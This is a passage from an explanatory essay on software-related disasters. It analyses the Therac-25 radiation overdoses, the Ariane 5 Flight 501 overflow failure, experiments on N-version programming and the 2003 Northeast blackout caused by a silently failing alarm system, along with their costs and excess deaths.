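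*Safety analysis of the Therac-25*, a sidebar to the 1993 article, reports that AECL carried out another analysis after the accidents, using a failure rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour for every software event, based on the machine's past performance. With the same assumption about hours, that is about 2.2 events a year across all eleven machines. There were actually six overdoses in just under 20 months, or about 3.7 a year. The sidebar criticizes the use of a single rate for all software errors, comparing it to giving every part of a car the same chance of failing, and the figure could not have shown which component to fix. The estimate should have been close, since it came from the machine's own record. Still, this crude count of past failures gave a far better idea of the danger than a detailed diagram that omitted the main cause.

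### The wrong diagnosis

AECL sent an engineer to Hamilton after the overdose in July 1985. The company could not reproduce the malfunction but suspected that one of the three small switches reporting the turntable's position had briefly failed. Its engineers simulated such a failure and found that one bad signal could leave the computer with an ambiguous position. They corrected this flaw and added a software check that the turntable was moving.

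Investigators can easily mistake a real flaw for the cause of an accident. AECL admitted to the FDA that it "cannot be firm on the exact cause", yet it told hospitals that the changes had improved safety by "at least five orders of magnitude", a factor of 100,000. Leveson's *Medical Devices* (1995), a later account of the case, suggests that AECL combined the typical failure probability of a microswitch, about 1 in 100,000, with the other interlocks. That calculation would be valid only if the safeguards failed independently, and relevant only if a switch had caused the overdose. A more reliable switch could not help if the software skipped the position check. Leveson and Turner think software was the more likely cause, because the machine's behaviour and the patient's injuries resembled those in Yakima in 1987, but they cannot prove it.

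Yakima's machine received the changes in early September 1985. That December, a woman treated there developed a burn in parallel stripes on her hip. Staff considered the slotted trays that shaped the beam as a possible cause, ruled out her chemotherapy, and X-rayed her heating pad to compare its wires with the stripes. A hospital physicist later wrote that they had not suspected an overdose because AECL had claimed to have made the machine safer.

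When the hospital asked AECL about the burn, the company replied in February 1986 that neither the machine nor an operator could have caused it. The letter gave two pages of technical reasons and added that there had apparently been no similar injuries. By then, AECL had investigated the Hamilton overdose, and the Marietta patient had sued the company. The mistaken diagnosis left the real fault in place and gave people a reason to dismiss the next injury. AECL then left each dismissed injury out of the safety record it quoted to other hospitals.

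A consultant hired by the Hamilton clinic had already recommended a better safeguard in September 1985, a potentiometer (a simple electrical position sensor) to measure the turntable's position independently of the computer. Canada's radiation regulator requested an independent interlock that November, and the clinic's lawyer did the same in January 1986. AECL did not agree to install one until after the sixth overdose. An independent interlock would probably have prevented that overdose, because the turntable was in the wrong position. It might not have prevented the Tyler accidents, where the turntable matched the mode on the screen but the beam settings were wrong.

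The Canadian regulator also wanted every dose-rate malfunction to require a full reset. AECL instead reduced the number of times an operator could resume treatment by pressing one key from five to three. A full reset would probably have spared the first Tyler patient the second burst of radiation, but not the initial one.

### Twenty months to withdrawal

On 3 June 1985, the Marietta patient told the technician, "You burned me," and the technician replied that this was impossible. Tim Still, the hospital's physicist, asked AECL whether the machine could deliver electrons without spreading the beam. Three days later, AECL's engineers said it could not. AECL later told the FDA that it had received no report of the accident until March 1986, though it recalled "some rather odd questions" from Still. Leveson and Turner conclude that some AECL administrators must have known about the accident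 by November 1985 because of the lawsuit over it.

The hospital had no legal duty to tell the FDA, because the rules applied only to manufacturers and importers. *Medical Devices* (1989), testimony by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, found that only about a quarter of the manufacturers the FDA expected to report problems had done so in any given year since 1985. However, the agency could not accurately determine how many had broken the rules.

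The Hamilton overdose led to a voluntary recall. The FDA classified the recall as Class II, the category for products whose likely harm is temporary or reversible, or that are unlikely to cause serious harm. AECL advised four American hospitals to visually check part of the machine before each treatment, but did not mention in its letter that a patient had been injured.

After the March 1986 accident in Tyler, two AECL engineers spent a day testing the machine and could not reproduce Malfunction 54. According to Fritz Hager, the hospital's physicist, AECL's staff said they knew of no other overdoses. They suggested an electrical fault, but an independent firm found none, and the hospital resumed treatment on 7 April. Four days later, the same operator made the same correction for another patient, and Malfunction 54 appeared again. Hager took the machine out of service immediately. He and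 the operator, who remembered what she had typed, repeated the sequence until they could produce the malfunction at will. AECL could not reproduce it until Hager explained that the typing had to be fast.

AECL reported the accidents to the FDA on 15 April and told hospitals to remove the cap from the up-arrow key and disable the switch beneath it. On 2 May the FDA declared the machine defective and criticised AECL's letter to hospitals for not describing the defect or its dangers. But treatment continued for another nine months while AECL and the FDA exchanged drafts of a repair plan.

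The FDA had good grounds for demanding more detail, because the first draft of AECL's corrective plan lacked enough information about the software and the company was slow to supply a test plan. But the delay was dangerous. After the January 1987 overdose, an AECL manager said that the changes planned since the Tyler accidents would have prevented it, but AECL had not yet installed them. Regulators could have stopped routine treatment while they reviewed the corrective plan. The argument against stopping was that the machines treated people with cancer. The Tyler machine alone had treated more than 500 patients before its first known accident.

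On 10 February 1987 the FDA told AECL to recommend that hospitals stop routine use of the Therac-25, except for patients whose need outweighed the risk. Canada's regulator took similar action. The FDA later raised the recall to Class I, its most serious category. According to GAO's *Medical Device Recalls*, only 48 of the 1,635 medical device recalls in fiscal years 1983 to 1988 were Class I.

AECL issued the final repair plan in July. It would correct both known coding errors and add a potentiometer on the turntable and a hardware circuit that would cut off the beam after one excessive pulse, whatever the software did. After a dose malfunction, the operator would now have to re-enter the whole treatment. Miller wrote that the FDA could not be certain it had found every software error, but was confident that the added protections would prevent catastrophic results.

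Withdrawal took 617 days, or just over 20 months, from the first burn to the FDA's notice. The final repair plan came nearly 26 months after the first burn. The first fatal overdose occurred more than nine months after the Marietta accident, so withdrawal within nine months of that accident would have prevented all three deaths from overdoses. Even withdrawal immediately after the second Tyler accident would have prevented the last death.

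### Leveson's reassessment in 2017

Leveson (2017), in *The Therac-25*, reviewed the causes thirty years later and found most of them still common. Engineers were still replacing hardware interlocks with software, including in aircraft and medical devices. Companies still assumed that software that had worked safely in one machine would be safe in another. Data recording had improved so much that investigators had trouble spotting danger signs in all the data. Leveson praised how the FDA responded once it understood the accidents, but judged its later follow-through weak.

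Radiation overdoses continued after the Therac-25. Teaching notes by Saltzer (1996, updated 2002) describe a 2001 incident in Panama in which a different type of machine overdosed 28 patients. Five of them died, which was more deaths than the Therac-25 had caused.

Investigators identified two software errors in the Therac-25, and correct code would have avoided both. This makes the case a partial exception to Leveson's view, which she still holds, that almost all software accidents come from flawed requirements. But one additional requirement would also have blocked both errors: an independent device should permit an X-ray-strength beam only when the X-ray equipment is in place. The final repair plan added an interlock for this purpose.

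Leveson criticizes probabilistic risk assessments most harshly. In every software accident she had investigated or read about over thirty years, such an assessment had persuaded decision-makers that the accident could not happen. This is strong evidence that the assessments can mislead, but because it comes only from systems that had accidents, it cannot show how often similar assessments turned out to be right.

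As an alternative, Leveson recommends the approach of the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which bases decisions on verifiable facts and does not allow predicted probabilities. The Navy had lost no submarine in the programme during its 54 years, after losing one every three years on average before it, although other changes may have contributed to that record. The objection to predicted probabilities is strongest against figures like AECL's 4 × 10⁻⁹, which had no failure data behind them. A count of past accidents is verifiable, but Leveson's standard would still rule out using it to estimate the probability of the next accident.

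The Therac-25 caused six harmful events, and its overdoses killed three people. Withdrawal took just over 20 months. The total cost is unknown. The lawsuits over the Marietta accident and the second Yakima accident ended in private settlements, and Leveson and Turner give no total for those or for the repairs. At Manifold's rate of $10 million a death, the three deaths come to $30 million.

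## Ariane 5 Flight 501: reused code outside the range it was written for

The fault in Ariane 5 would have stopped any rocket on the same flight path, and it destroyed the first one to fly, whereas the Therac-25's coding errors took effect so rarely that engineers struggled to reproduce them. The European Space Agency (ESA) developed Ariane 5 to replace Ariane 4 and reused the older rocket's navigation unit with its software almost unchanged. Furniss, a journalist at Flight International, counted 57 successful Ariane 4 launches with that unit.

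### From one number to a lost rocket

The unit, called an inertial reference system, contained gyroscopes, accelerometers and a small computer that worked out the rocket's orientation and speed. Ariane 5 carried two, running at the same time. The main computer used data from the active unit to steer the rocket by swivelling the engine nozzles, and would switch to the backup if the active unit failed.

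The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board reconstructed the flight of 4 June 1996 from radio data and the memories of both inertial reference units, which searchers recovered from the swamps and savannah around the launch site in French Guiana. The time of lift-off comes from ESA's *Flight 501 failure* (1996), the agency's first account of the accident.

| Seconds after main engine ignition | Event |
|---|---|
| −3 | The navigation units switch to flight mode |
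| 7.5 | The solid boosters ignite and the rocket lifts off |
| 36.7 | The backup unit shuts down |
| About 0.05 later | The active unit shuts down for the same reason |
| 37 to 39 | The nozzles swing to their limits and the rocket veers |
| 39 | The rocket breaks up and destroys itself |

When the active unit failed, the main computer could not switch to the backup, which had stopped one data cycle earlier. The active unit then sent a diagnostic pattern instead of measurements. The main computer processed this pattern as flight data and commanded a large correction for a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel, and the force of the air pulled the boosters off the main stage. This separation triggered the self-destruct system, as its designers intended.

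Both units stopped because of the *horizontal bias*, an internal value that rises with the rocket's horizontal speed. The program stored it in a 64-bit format that can hold fractions and very large numbers, then converted it to a 16-bit signed integer, which can't hold a value above 32,767.

Suppose the bias grew by 200 a second on Ariane 4. After 40 seconds of flight it would have reached 8,000, about a quarter of the 32,767 limit. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times as fast, so its bias would have grown by about 1,000 a second and passed the limit after 33 seconds. These growth rates are invented, but the real units did stop about 30 seconds after lift-off.

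A signed 16-bit integer cannot hold 33,000. A program that stored the number's binary form, 1000000011101000, as a signed integer would read it back as −32,536. The Therac-25's counter overflowed without warning in much the same way. Ariane's software detected the overflow and raised an *exception*, a signal that an operation has failed. Detecting the error should have helped, but the unit's specification required the processor to shut down after any exception.

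### Three unprotected variables

Engineers had looked for this kind of error by analysing every operation that could raise an exception, and they found seven variables at risk. They protected four and left three unprotected, including the horizontal bias. The board heard that they did this to meet a target of 80 per cent for the computer's maximum workload, since each protection takes processing time.

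The engineers left some variables unprotected because they reasoned that these were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety. They were right for Ariane 4, because the bias could not reach the limit on that rocket's flight path. But the board found no evidence that anyone had checked the reasoning against trajectory data, and nobody had fully worked out what values the bias could take after lift-off. Several partners at different contractual levels had agreed to the decision. The source code did not refer directly to the justification, so an outside reviewer could easily have missed the assumption.

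### Why the alignment program was still running

The conversion was part of a program that aligned the unit before launch and had no purpose in flight. The program found the vertical from gravity and north from the Earth's rotation. It assumed that the rocket was standing still in a known place, so its results were meaningless once the rocket moved.

The alignment program kept running because of a feature that designers had added to earlier Ariane rockets more than ten years before. Ariane 4's units switched to flight mode nine seconds before ignition. If controllers halted the countdown in the next few seconds, a normal realignment would take at least 45 minutes, and they might miss a short launch window. The designers therefore let alignment continue for 50 seconds after the switch, which gave the ground equipment time to take back control. Controllers used the feature once, in 1989.

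Ariane 5 had a different countdown and did not need the feature. The project kept it so that the two rockets would share software, and the board presumed that engineers were reluctant to change a program that worked. On Ariane 5 the alignment program would have stopped by itself 47 seconds after ignition, about ten seconds after the overflow.

The reluctance was understandable, because the unit's run of 57 successes suggested that it failed on fewer than 5 per cent of flights. At a 5 per cent failure rate, such a run would have had only about a one-in-20 chance. But all 57 flights followed Ariane 4's trajectory, and the same code was certain to fail on Ariane 5's.

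Le Lann (1996), in *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, proposes a stricter condition for reuse, that engineers first prove the design solves a problem at least as demanding as the new one. For the navigation unit, engineers could have compared the horizontal speeds of the two rockets, but only if they knew what speed the unit could handle, and its specification stated no such limit. The board argued that declaring limits should be mandatory for every device on which a mission depends.

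### Two units with the same fault

Backups work well against random failures. If each of two units has a one-in-1,000 chance of failing during a flight, and the failures are independent, both will fail on one flight in a million. A common-mode failure removes this protection, because the chance of losing both units is then the same as the chance of losing one.

The board traced the shutdown rule to a culture in the Ariane programme of considering only random hardware failures. If a chip breaks, its unit's output is unreliable, so it makes sense to turn that unit off and use the other. But on Flight 501 the rule switched off "two still healthy critical units of equipment". Restarting them was no use, because a unit cannot easily recalculate a rocket's orientation in flight. The board suggested that the units could instead have kept sending their best estimates.

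Le Lann points out that adding more identical units would not have helped, and that engineers who cannot prove a design correct should use backups with different designs. One way to do this is *N-version programming*, in which separate teams write programs from the same specification and the system acts on the majority result. Such a system should be very reliable if the programs fail independently.

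### Testing independence with 27 programs

In 1986, ten years before Ariane 5 flew, Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program that decided from radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor missile. They all used the same specification, which the researchers had revised after an earlier experiment exposed ambiguities. The researchers told the students not to discuss the project with one another.

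Each program had to pass its own set of 200 randomly generated tests, so that a shared set would not remove the same faults from every program. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million new inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1 per cent of inputs. To find how often failures should coincide by chance, Knight and Leveson calculated the probability that more than one program fails on a given input:

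P(more than one) = 1 − P(none) − P(exactly one).

With the measured failure rates and independent failures, this gives about 126 inputs in a million. The actual number was 1,255, ten times as many. On two inputs, eight programs failed together. The difference is far too large to be chance:

z = (1,255 − 126) / √126 ≈ 100,

when a value above 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99 per cent level.

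Some pairs failed together much more often than that. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one California program failed on all of them. If their failures had been independent, the expected number of shared failures would have been 0.3.

About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the computer rounds its numbers. Three points on a straight line form an angle of 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer who used the angle to test for a straight line handled only one of those values. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places. Testing may also remove unusual mistakes more easily than common ones, because test writers share the common misconceptions.

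The experiment covered only one problem, the programs had at most 1,004 lines, and most of the programmers had less than a year of experience outside their degrees. Algirdas Avizienis, a leading proponent of N-version programming, argued that a more rigorous development process would have removed most of the faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson replied that their critics had no data to support this. They also cited a NASA-led study of 20 programs from four universities, which also found that failures were not independent.

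Separate versions still helped. According to the reply, groups of three programs failed on about 40 inputs in a million on average, compared with about 700 for a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the measured failure rates imply that groups of three would have failed on about one in a million. An engineer who assumed independence would have underestimated the risk by a factor of roughly 40. Butler and Finelli add in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment could justify assuming independence for systems that must almost never fail.

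A separately written backup might have saved Ariane 5 if its programmers had happened to store the bias in a larger format. But they would have worked from a specification that left out the new trajectory and required a shutdown after any exception. The students in the experiment shared faults even though their specification was sound. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports new interest in the method now that AI has made extra versions cheap to write. Versions written by one AI model may share faults too.

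### Software engineering or system engineering

The board concluded that the cause was "specification and design errors in the software of the inertial reference system". Le Lann, a researcher at the French computing institute INRIA, disagreed, arguing that the software engineers had correctly implemented what they were given and that the faults lay in *system engineering*, the work of turning what a rocket must do into complete specifications for each component. Le Lann listed ten such faults: three in the requirements, five in the design of the onboard computing system and two in its sizing.

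Le Lann's best argument is that the rocket would still have crashed if the project had built the same conversion into a chip with the same 16 bits of space. The board would then have blamed a hardware design error. A program that engineers had proved correct against its specification would have failed too.

Much of the board's evidence supports Le Lann. The partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's requirements and specification. The supplier therefore never tested the unit against an Ariane 5 flight, although it did test it in environmental conditions harsher than the rocket would expose it to. It could have simulated the flight by feeding in simulated accelerations while a turntable reproduced the rocket's rotation. The board found that this test would have exposed the fault.

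The project had another chance to catch the error in its *closed-loop* simulations, in which the main computer's commands change a simulated flight and the changed flight feeds back into the computer. Engineers ran many of these, but with software models in place of the navigation units. They had planned to include the real units but decided against it in 1992. They argued that the units were already fully tested, that the test signals were too imprecise to check navigation accuracy, and that only a model could simulate certain failures. The board accepted these arguments as technically valid but thought it would have been better to test the whole system with the real units, even if less accurately. After the accident, a simulation using the unit's software and the flight's actual trajectory reproduced the failure.

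ESA also came to agree in part with Le Lann's diagnosis. ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996) blamed "shortcomings in the system approach concerning the software" for the failure to detect the fault. De Dalmau and Gigou wrote in *Ariane-5* that the project had treated each piece of equipment as a single item and had not studied the software inside it in the same detail. ESA and its partners therefore made the lead contractor "software architect", a new role responsible for checking how all the programs worked together.

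Le Lann's case is weaker on the unprotected conversion. Engineers had examined the code, identified the horizontal bias as a risk and decided not to protect it. That was partly a software decision, and a simple cap on the value would probably have saved the flight, because nothing needed the result after lift-off. Le Lann also describes the bias as a value that determined the nozzle commands, whereas the board describes it as an internal indicator of alignment precision. The board's recommendations include complete closed-loop tests and trajectory data in specifications, although Le Lann complains that they deal almost entirely with software engineering.

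Both diagnoses describe a requirements error, and they differ more over whose job it was to prevent the accident than over what happened. Le Lann also claims that a method based on mathematical proof would have prevented it. This is harder to accept, because a proof would have needed the correct range of horizontal speeds, and the partners had chosen not to supply the trajectory. Le Lann's method would have forced somebody to ask for the range, but a checklist could have done that too.

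### No deaths and two separate bills

Nobody on the ground died, because the launch site's safety measures did not depend on the navigation software. De Dalmau and Gigou report that the debris fell well inside the zone the flight safety team had calculated. The heaviest pieces landed one to two kilometres east of the launch pad.

Flight 501 was the only harmful event, and the time to withdrawal was effectively zero. No other Ariane 5 was in service, and ESA held back the second rocket until engineers had corrected the software. Ariane 4 could keep flying with the old code because its trajectory stayed within the range the code was written for.

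Estimates of the cost range from about $320 million to $7 billion, mainly because they measure different things. Gleick's *1 Teensy Little Bug, 1 Humongous Crash* (1996) gives $7 billion as the cost of developing Ariane 5 over ten years, not as a loss. Furniss's early report put the new measures at up to $320 million.

ESA's *Qualification of Ariane-5 plan of action for a resumption of flights* (1996) put the cost to the rocket programme at 288 million ECU, the European accounting currency that preceded the euro. That was about $360 million at $1.25 to the ECU, in line with the figure of more than $360 million in a later article by Furniss and close to Le Lann's 1.9 billion francs, or about $370 million. In December, ESA (1996) raised its estimate to 313 million ECU, or roughly $390 million.

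These figures for the rocket programme exclude the cargo, four scientific satellites called Cluster, which Flight International valued at $500 million. Credland and Schmidt report in *The Resurrection of the Cluster Scientific Mission* that rebuilding all four to the original design would have cost about 351 million ECU. ESA instead approved a replacement that used spare parts and Russian rockets, for 214 million ECU. Flight International later put the cost of this replacement at $248 million.

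Adding the December estimate for the rocket programme to the cost of the replacement satellites gives about $640 million, not counting the instruments that national agencies paid for themselves. The Independent reported at the time that the rocket and satellites were together worth around £500 million, or roughly $770 million, and that neither was insured. That figure is higher because it covers what the explosion destroyed, not what ESA spent to recover. The two figures should not be added together, because the extra spending on the rocket programme already helps to pay for another test flight. Counting the satellites at their full $500 million raises the first total only to about $890 million, just short of the $1 billion threshold for a serious disaster.

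## The 2003 Northeast blackout: an alarm system that stopped without warning

On 14 August 2003, the alarm program in FirstEnergy's control room in Ohio failed and stopped issuing alarms. For about an hour and a half, the operators took the lack of alarms to mean that their grid was in order, while three of their most important power lines failed. The program did not control any equipment, whereas Ariane 5's navigation units sent false readings to a computer that steered the rocket.

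### Keeping a grid ready for its next loss

Operators in a grid control room keep supply equal to demand and every line within its limits. In 2003 nobody could store much electricity economically, so power plants had to generate it at the instant customers used it. Operators have little control over the route electricity takes, because current spreads over every available path. When one line switches off, its current moves to the others at once.

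Suppose three identical lines feed a city. Each can carry 100 units, and each is carrying 60. If one fails, the other two carry 90 each and nobody in the city notices. But one more failure would put all 180 units on the last line. The operators have to act before that happens, by starting generators inside the city or cutting off some customers until the two lines together carry no more than 100 units.

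The *N-1 rule* requires that a grid always be able to survive the loss of its most important line or generator. Industry standards gave operators 30 minutes after a loss to restore that ability, which they could do only if they knew about the loss.

FirstEnergy's operators relied on an energy management system, a group of computers that collected readings from substations and power plants. No person can follow thousands of readings at once, so an alarm program compared them with set limits. It alerted the operators with sounds, signals on their screens and a printed log whenever a line switched off or a voltage left its safe range. Unlike many other control rooms, FirstEnergy's had no wall map showing the state of every major line. A regional coordinator, the Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO), monitored 37 grid areas, including FirstEnergy's.

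### From the first tree to the cascade

The day was hot, but demand in FirstEnergy's area stayed about 9 per cent below its record. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force reconstructed the afternoon from computer records, recorded telephone calls and interviews.

| Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:15 | MISO's main program for assessing the grid stops giving usable results |
| 13:31 | A large generator near Cleveland shuts down |
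| 14:14 | FirstEnergy's alarm program delivers its last valid alarm |
| 14:41 | The server running the alarm program fails, and a backup takes over |
| 14:54 | The backup fails |
| 15:05 | The Harding-Chamberlin line touches a tree and switches off |
| 15:08 | Computer staff restart the main server, but the alarms stay frozen |
| 15:32 | The Hanna-Juniper line touches a tree and switches off |
| 15:41 | The Star-South Canton line touches a tree for the third time and stays off |
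| 15:42 | An operator tells the computer staff that nothing is updating |
| 16:06 | The Sammis-Star line switches off under overload |
| 16:13 | More than 508 generating units at 265 power plants have shut down |

Just before 15:05 the grid could still have survived any one of more than 800 possible losses, according to the Task Force's modelling. All three lines failed because FirstEnergy had let trees grow too tall beneath them. Heavily loaded lines heat up and sag, but Harding-Chamberlin was carrying only 44 per cent of its rated load when it failed, and the other two were at 88 and 93 per cent of their emergency ratings. Under Star-South Canton, investigators found the stump of a 14-year-old tree in the middle of the corridor. FirstEnergy cleared its corridors every five years, so if it had kept to that schedule, at least two rounds of clearing had left the tree standing. A crew trimming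 trees three spans away saw Hanna-Juniper touch a tree.

Each loss pushed more current onto a network of smaller lines, which began to sag and fail in turn. By 16:06 the Sammis-Star line was badly overloaded, and a protective relay switched it off although nothing had touched it. Relays of this type divide a line's voltage by its current. A short circuit lowers the voltage and raises the current, so a low result usually indicates a fault. The Task Force put the voltage at about 91 per cent of normal and the current at 120 per cent of the line's rating, which gives

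0.91 / 1.20 ≈ 0.76,

or about a quarter less than at normal voltage and full load. The relay could not distinguish this overload from a distant short circuit, and it worked as its designers intended.

Relays across the region then switched off other lines in the same way. These interlocks protected lines and generators from damage, but each line they switched off shifted more current onto the remaining lines. Within about seven minutes the blackout had spread from Ohio to New York and Ontario. It stopped spreading after the north-east had separated from the rest of the eastern grid and broken into smaller pieces. Most of New England kept its power because it had enough generation of its own.

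### Two processes writing at once

FirstEnergy had used its energy management system, GE's XA/21, since 1995. Investigators soon understood the trees, but the reason for the alarm failure took longer to find. Mike Unum, a manager at GE Energy, explained it in The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug*. The system contained about four million lines of code, around a million of them in the alarm routine, and the cause was a race condition:

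1. Two processes needed to change the same data structure. A program should let only one process write to such a structure at a time.
2. A coding error in one process allowed both to write at once, if they tried within a window of milliseconds.
3. Their overlapping changes corrupted the structure, and the alarm program entered an endless loop.
4. New readings piled up behind the stalled program and overflowed the memory set aside for them.

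GE did not describe the structure, but an invented example shows how corruption can cause a loop. Suppose the program keeps its alarms in a chain, where each entry gives the location of the next and the last is marked "end". One process is placing alarm B after alarm A while another is placing A after B. If their changes overlap, A can point to B while B points back to A. A program that reads until it finds the end will then loop forever.

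The alarm program was stuck in an endless loop but still running, so it did not trigger the automatic messages that a server crash would have. The main server failed 27 minutes after the last alarm, possibly because of the stalled program, a backlog of data for remote terminals, or both. The system then moved the alarm program to the backup server in its stalled state, and the backup failed 13 minutes later. This was a common-mode failure like Ariane's, except that the backup received the problem from the main server instead of encountering it independently.

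Engineers needed about eight weeks to find the error. They reproduced it only by adding delays to the code and feeding the system alarms. The delays slowed the system enough to expose the clash. Unum doubted that more testing beforehand would have helped, since XA/21 systems had run for more than three million hours without triggering the error.

Three million hours is less reassuring than it sounds. When a failure has not occurred in *T* hours, the upper limit on its rate, at 95 per cent confidence, is about 3/*T*. Here that is one failure per million hours. More than 100 utilities used the XA/21, and 100 systems running all year accumulate

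100 × 8,760 = 876,000 hours.

The clean record was therefore compatible with nearly one such failure a year somewhere in the world.

Peter Neumann, a computer scientist at SRI International, objected in the same article that makers of critical systems were ignoring a large body of research on building robust software. Unum is probably right that ordinary tests would have missed a window of milliseconds. But a separate program could have sent a test alarm every minute and warned the operators if the alarm failed to appear. This was the most useful safeguard, and it did not depend on finding the error.

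### An hour and a half of silence

FirstEnergy had no such check, and an operator's screen looks much the same when the alarms have failed as when nothing is wrong. The harm came from a loss of information, as in the chlorine accident of November 2026, when a warning email was not delivered. The race condition was a coding error, but the missing check was a requirements error, because nobody had specified that the system must report the failure of its own alarms.

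The missing alarms also led operators to reject correct information. At 14:32 the neighbouring utility, American Electric Power, called to say that the Star-South Canton line had briefly switched off. FirstEnergy's operators did not pursue it because they had received no alarm. When American Electric Power called again at 15:19 with confirmation from its own equipment, an operator replied that without any alarms he saw no problem. Staff at the Perry nuclear plant reported voltage spikes three times. After the second line had failed, an operator still thought the trouble was "somebody else's problem".

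The rest of the energy management system kept collecting mostly valid readings and sending them to MISO and American Electric Power. Operators could have seen the true state of the grid from the same room by checking the lines one screen at a time, if they had known they needed to. There were other clues while both servers were down. Screens that normally refreshed every one to three seconds took as long as 59 seconds, and many of the paper charts drew flat lines. On a normal day, the alarm log would have printed scores of routine messages in that time.

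The system automatically paged FirstEnergy's computer staff when the servers failed, but they did not tell the operators. When they restarted the main server at 15:08, its diagnostics showed every process running, and they did not ask the control room whether the alarms worked. The operators and computer staff later considered shutting down and restarting the whole system, but decided against it because they would have seen even less of the grid during the restart. A full restart early the next morning brought the alarms back.

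MISO could have warned FirstEnergy, but its assessment program was not working for most of the afternoon, for unrelated reasons. An analyst had corrected a wrong input, forgotten to switch the program's automatic runs back on, and gone to lunch. Colleagues noticed, but the program failed again because its model wrongly showed a line in southern Ohio as working. It was fully working again at 16:04, two minutes before the cascade.

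### How much the software fault mattered

The Task Force sorted the causes into four groups: FirstEnergy did not understand how vulnerable the Cleveland-Akron area was to falling voltage, its operators did not know what was happening on their grid, it had not controlled tree growth near its power lines, and the regional coordinators gave too little help. The alarm failure belongs to the second group.

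The North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), the industry body that wrote the reliability standards, also investigated. Its July 2004 report, *August 14, 2003, Blackout*, lists nine causes, none of which is the race condition. NERC looked for causes in what people and organisations had done or failed to do, remarking that "blaming a tree for contacting a line serves no useful purpose". Its list includes the lack of a detector for alarm failures, and the computer staff's failure to tell the operators that the alarms had failed or to test them after the restart.

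NERC called each of the nine causes necessary, but it also made the weaker claim that removing any one "could have" prevented the blackout. The alarm failure is a good case for testing whether the stronger claim holds.

With working alarms, the operators would have learned of the first line's failure at 15:05, an hour before the cascade. The N-1 rule would then have required them to restore their safety margin by 15:35, but the second line failed at 15:32. They could therefore have followed the rule and still lost two lines. The third line failed less than ten minutes after the second.

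The operators also had few good options. NERC found that FirstEnergy had no generators it could adjust to relieve the overload within 30 minutes. It suggested that informed operators might have switched the first line back on in an emergency, but the Task Force thought this was unlikely to work while trees stood in the way.

The remaining option was to cut off customers deliberately. The Task Force estimated that disconnecting 1,500 megawatts around Cleveland and Akron before Sammis-Star failed could have averted the blackout. That was 22 per cent of the area's demand. NERC put the figure at 2,000 megawatts after the third line failed, or 2,500 after a substation failure at 15:59. FirstEnergy could disconnect few customers remotely, and its operators had never practised for an emergency on a simulator.

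Working alarms would probably have made a regional blackout considerably less likely, but they would not have ruled it out, because the operators might still have failed to act. At about 15:45 the shift supervisor told his manager that they seemed to be losing the system, yet in the 20 minutes that remained they neither declared an emergency nor disconnected any customers. By then, however, lines were failing faster than anyone could explain. An hour of accurate alarms, beginning with a single lost line, would have been much easier to handle, and MISO and the neighbouring utilities could have helped.

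If FirstEnergy had trimmed its trees, the alarm failure alone would almost certainly not have cut off anyone's power. A stalled alarm program does not switch off lines, and the grid was secure when a line first touched a tree. FirstEnergy's alarms had also failed before, though in different ways, and one employee told investigators that such failures were not unusual. However, NERC warns that low voltages had left the area at risk of a different collapse if the Perry nuclear plant had shut down that afternoon.

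If an alarm system fails silently at a random moment, the chance that an unrelated emergency begins before anyone notices is roughly proportional to how long the failure goes unnoticed. A test that revealed the failure within one minute instead of 90 would have made that coincidence about 90 times less likely, even with the coding error still in place.

### What the blackout cost

Some parts of the United States had no power for four days, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week. The official American cost estimate of $4 billion to $10 billion comes from a study by ELCON, an electricity consumers' group. For Canada, the Task Force reports that national output fell by 0.7 per cent in August, that a net 18.9 million hours of work were lost, and that Ontario's manufacturers shipped C$2.3 billion less than they otherwise would have. These figures overlap, so adding them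 would count some losses twice.

The Task Force's opening summary of the damage gives no death toll. Fox News' *Spike in deaths blamed on 2003 NYC power outage* points out that official disaster tolls usually include only deaths directly attributable to the event. In a blackout, these include deaths from carbon monoxide when a generator is run indoors and from fires started by candles.

Most of the harm is less visible. *Power Outage Preparedness and Concern among Vulnerable New York City Residents* describes how the 2003 blackout stopped lifts, refrigerators and the pumps that supply water to buildings taller than six floors. Someone with a weak heart might climb 12 flights of stairs and die the next day. The death certificate would list heart disease, and nobody could prove that a working lift would have saved them. *Health Effects of Coastal Storms and Flooding in Urban Areas* adds slower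 ambulances and closed pharmacies to the likely causes of harm.

Researchers therefore estimate *excess deaths*, the number of deaths above what they would have expected without the event. Anderson and Bell (2012) did this for New York City, using data from 1987 to 2005 and allowing for weather, season and long-term trends. During the blackout, accidental deaths rose by 122 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 28 to 287 per cent) and deaths from disease rose by 25 per cent (12 to 41 per cent). They estimated about 90 excess deaths in total, an increase of 28 per cent.

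These percentages also show roughly how the deaths divide. If *x* is the share of expected deaths that are accidental, then

1.22*x* + 0.25(1 − *x*) = 0.28,

so *x* is about 0.03. New York would have expected some 320 deaths in the period (90 / 0.28), about ten of them accidental. The blackout then added about 12 accidental deaths and nearly 80 from disease. A count limited to obvious accidents would have missed most of the toll.

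The power cut across Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 left a similar gap between reported and estimated deaths. Officials reported eight deaths. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026) estimated 167 excess deaths in Spain over three days, with an interval of 28 to 300, and found no clear increase in Portugal. An earlier paper, *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* (García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues, 2025), estimated 147, but its interval, −35 to 330, included zero. Several thousand people die in Spain in any three days, so an extra 150 deaths are hard to distinguish from ordinary variation.

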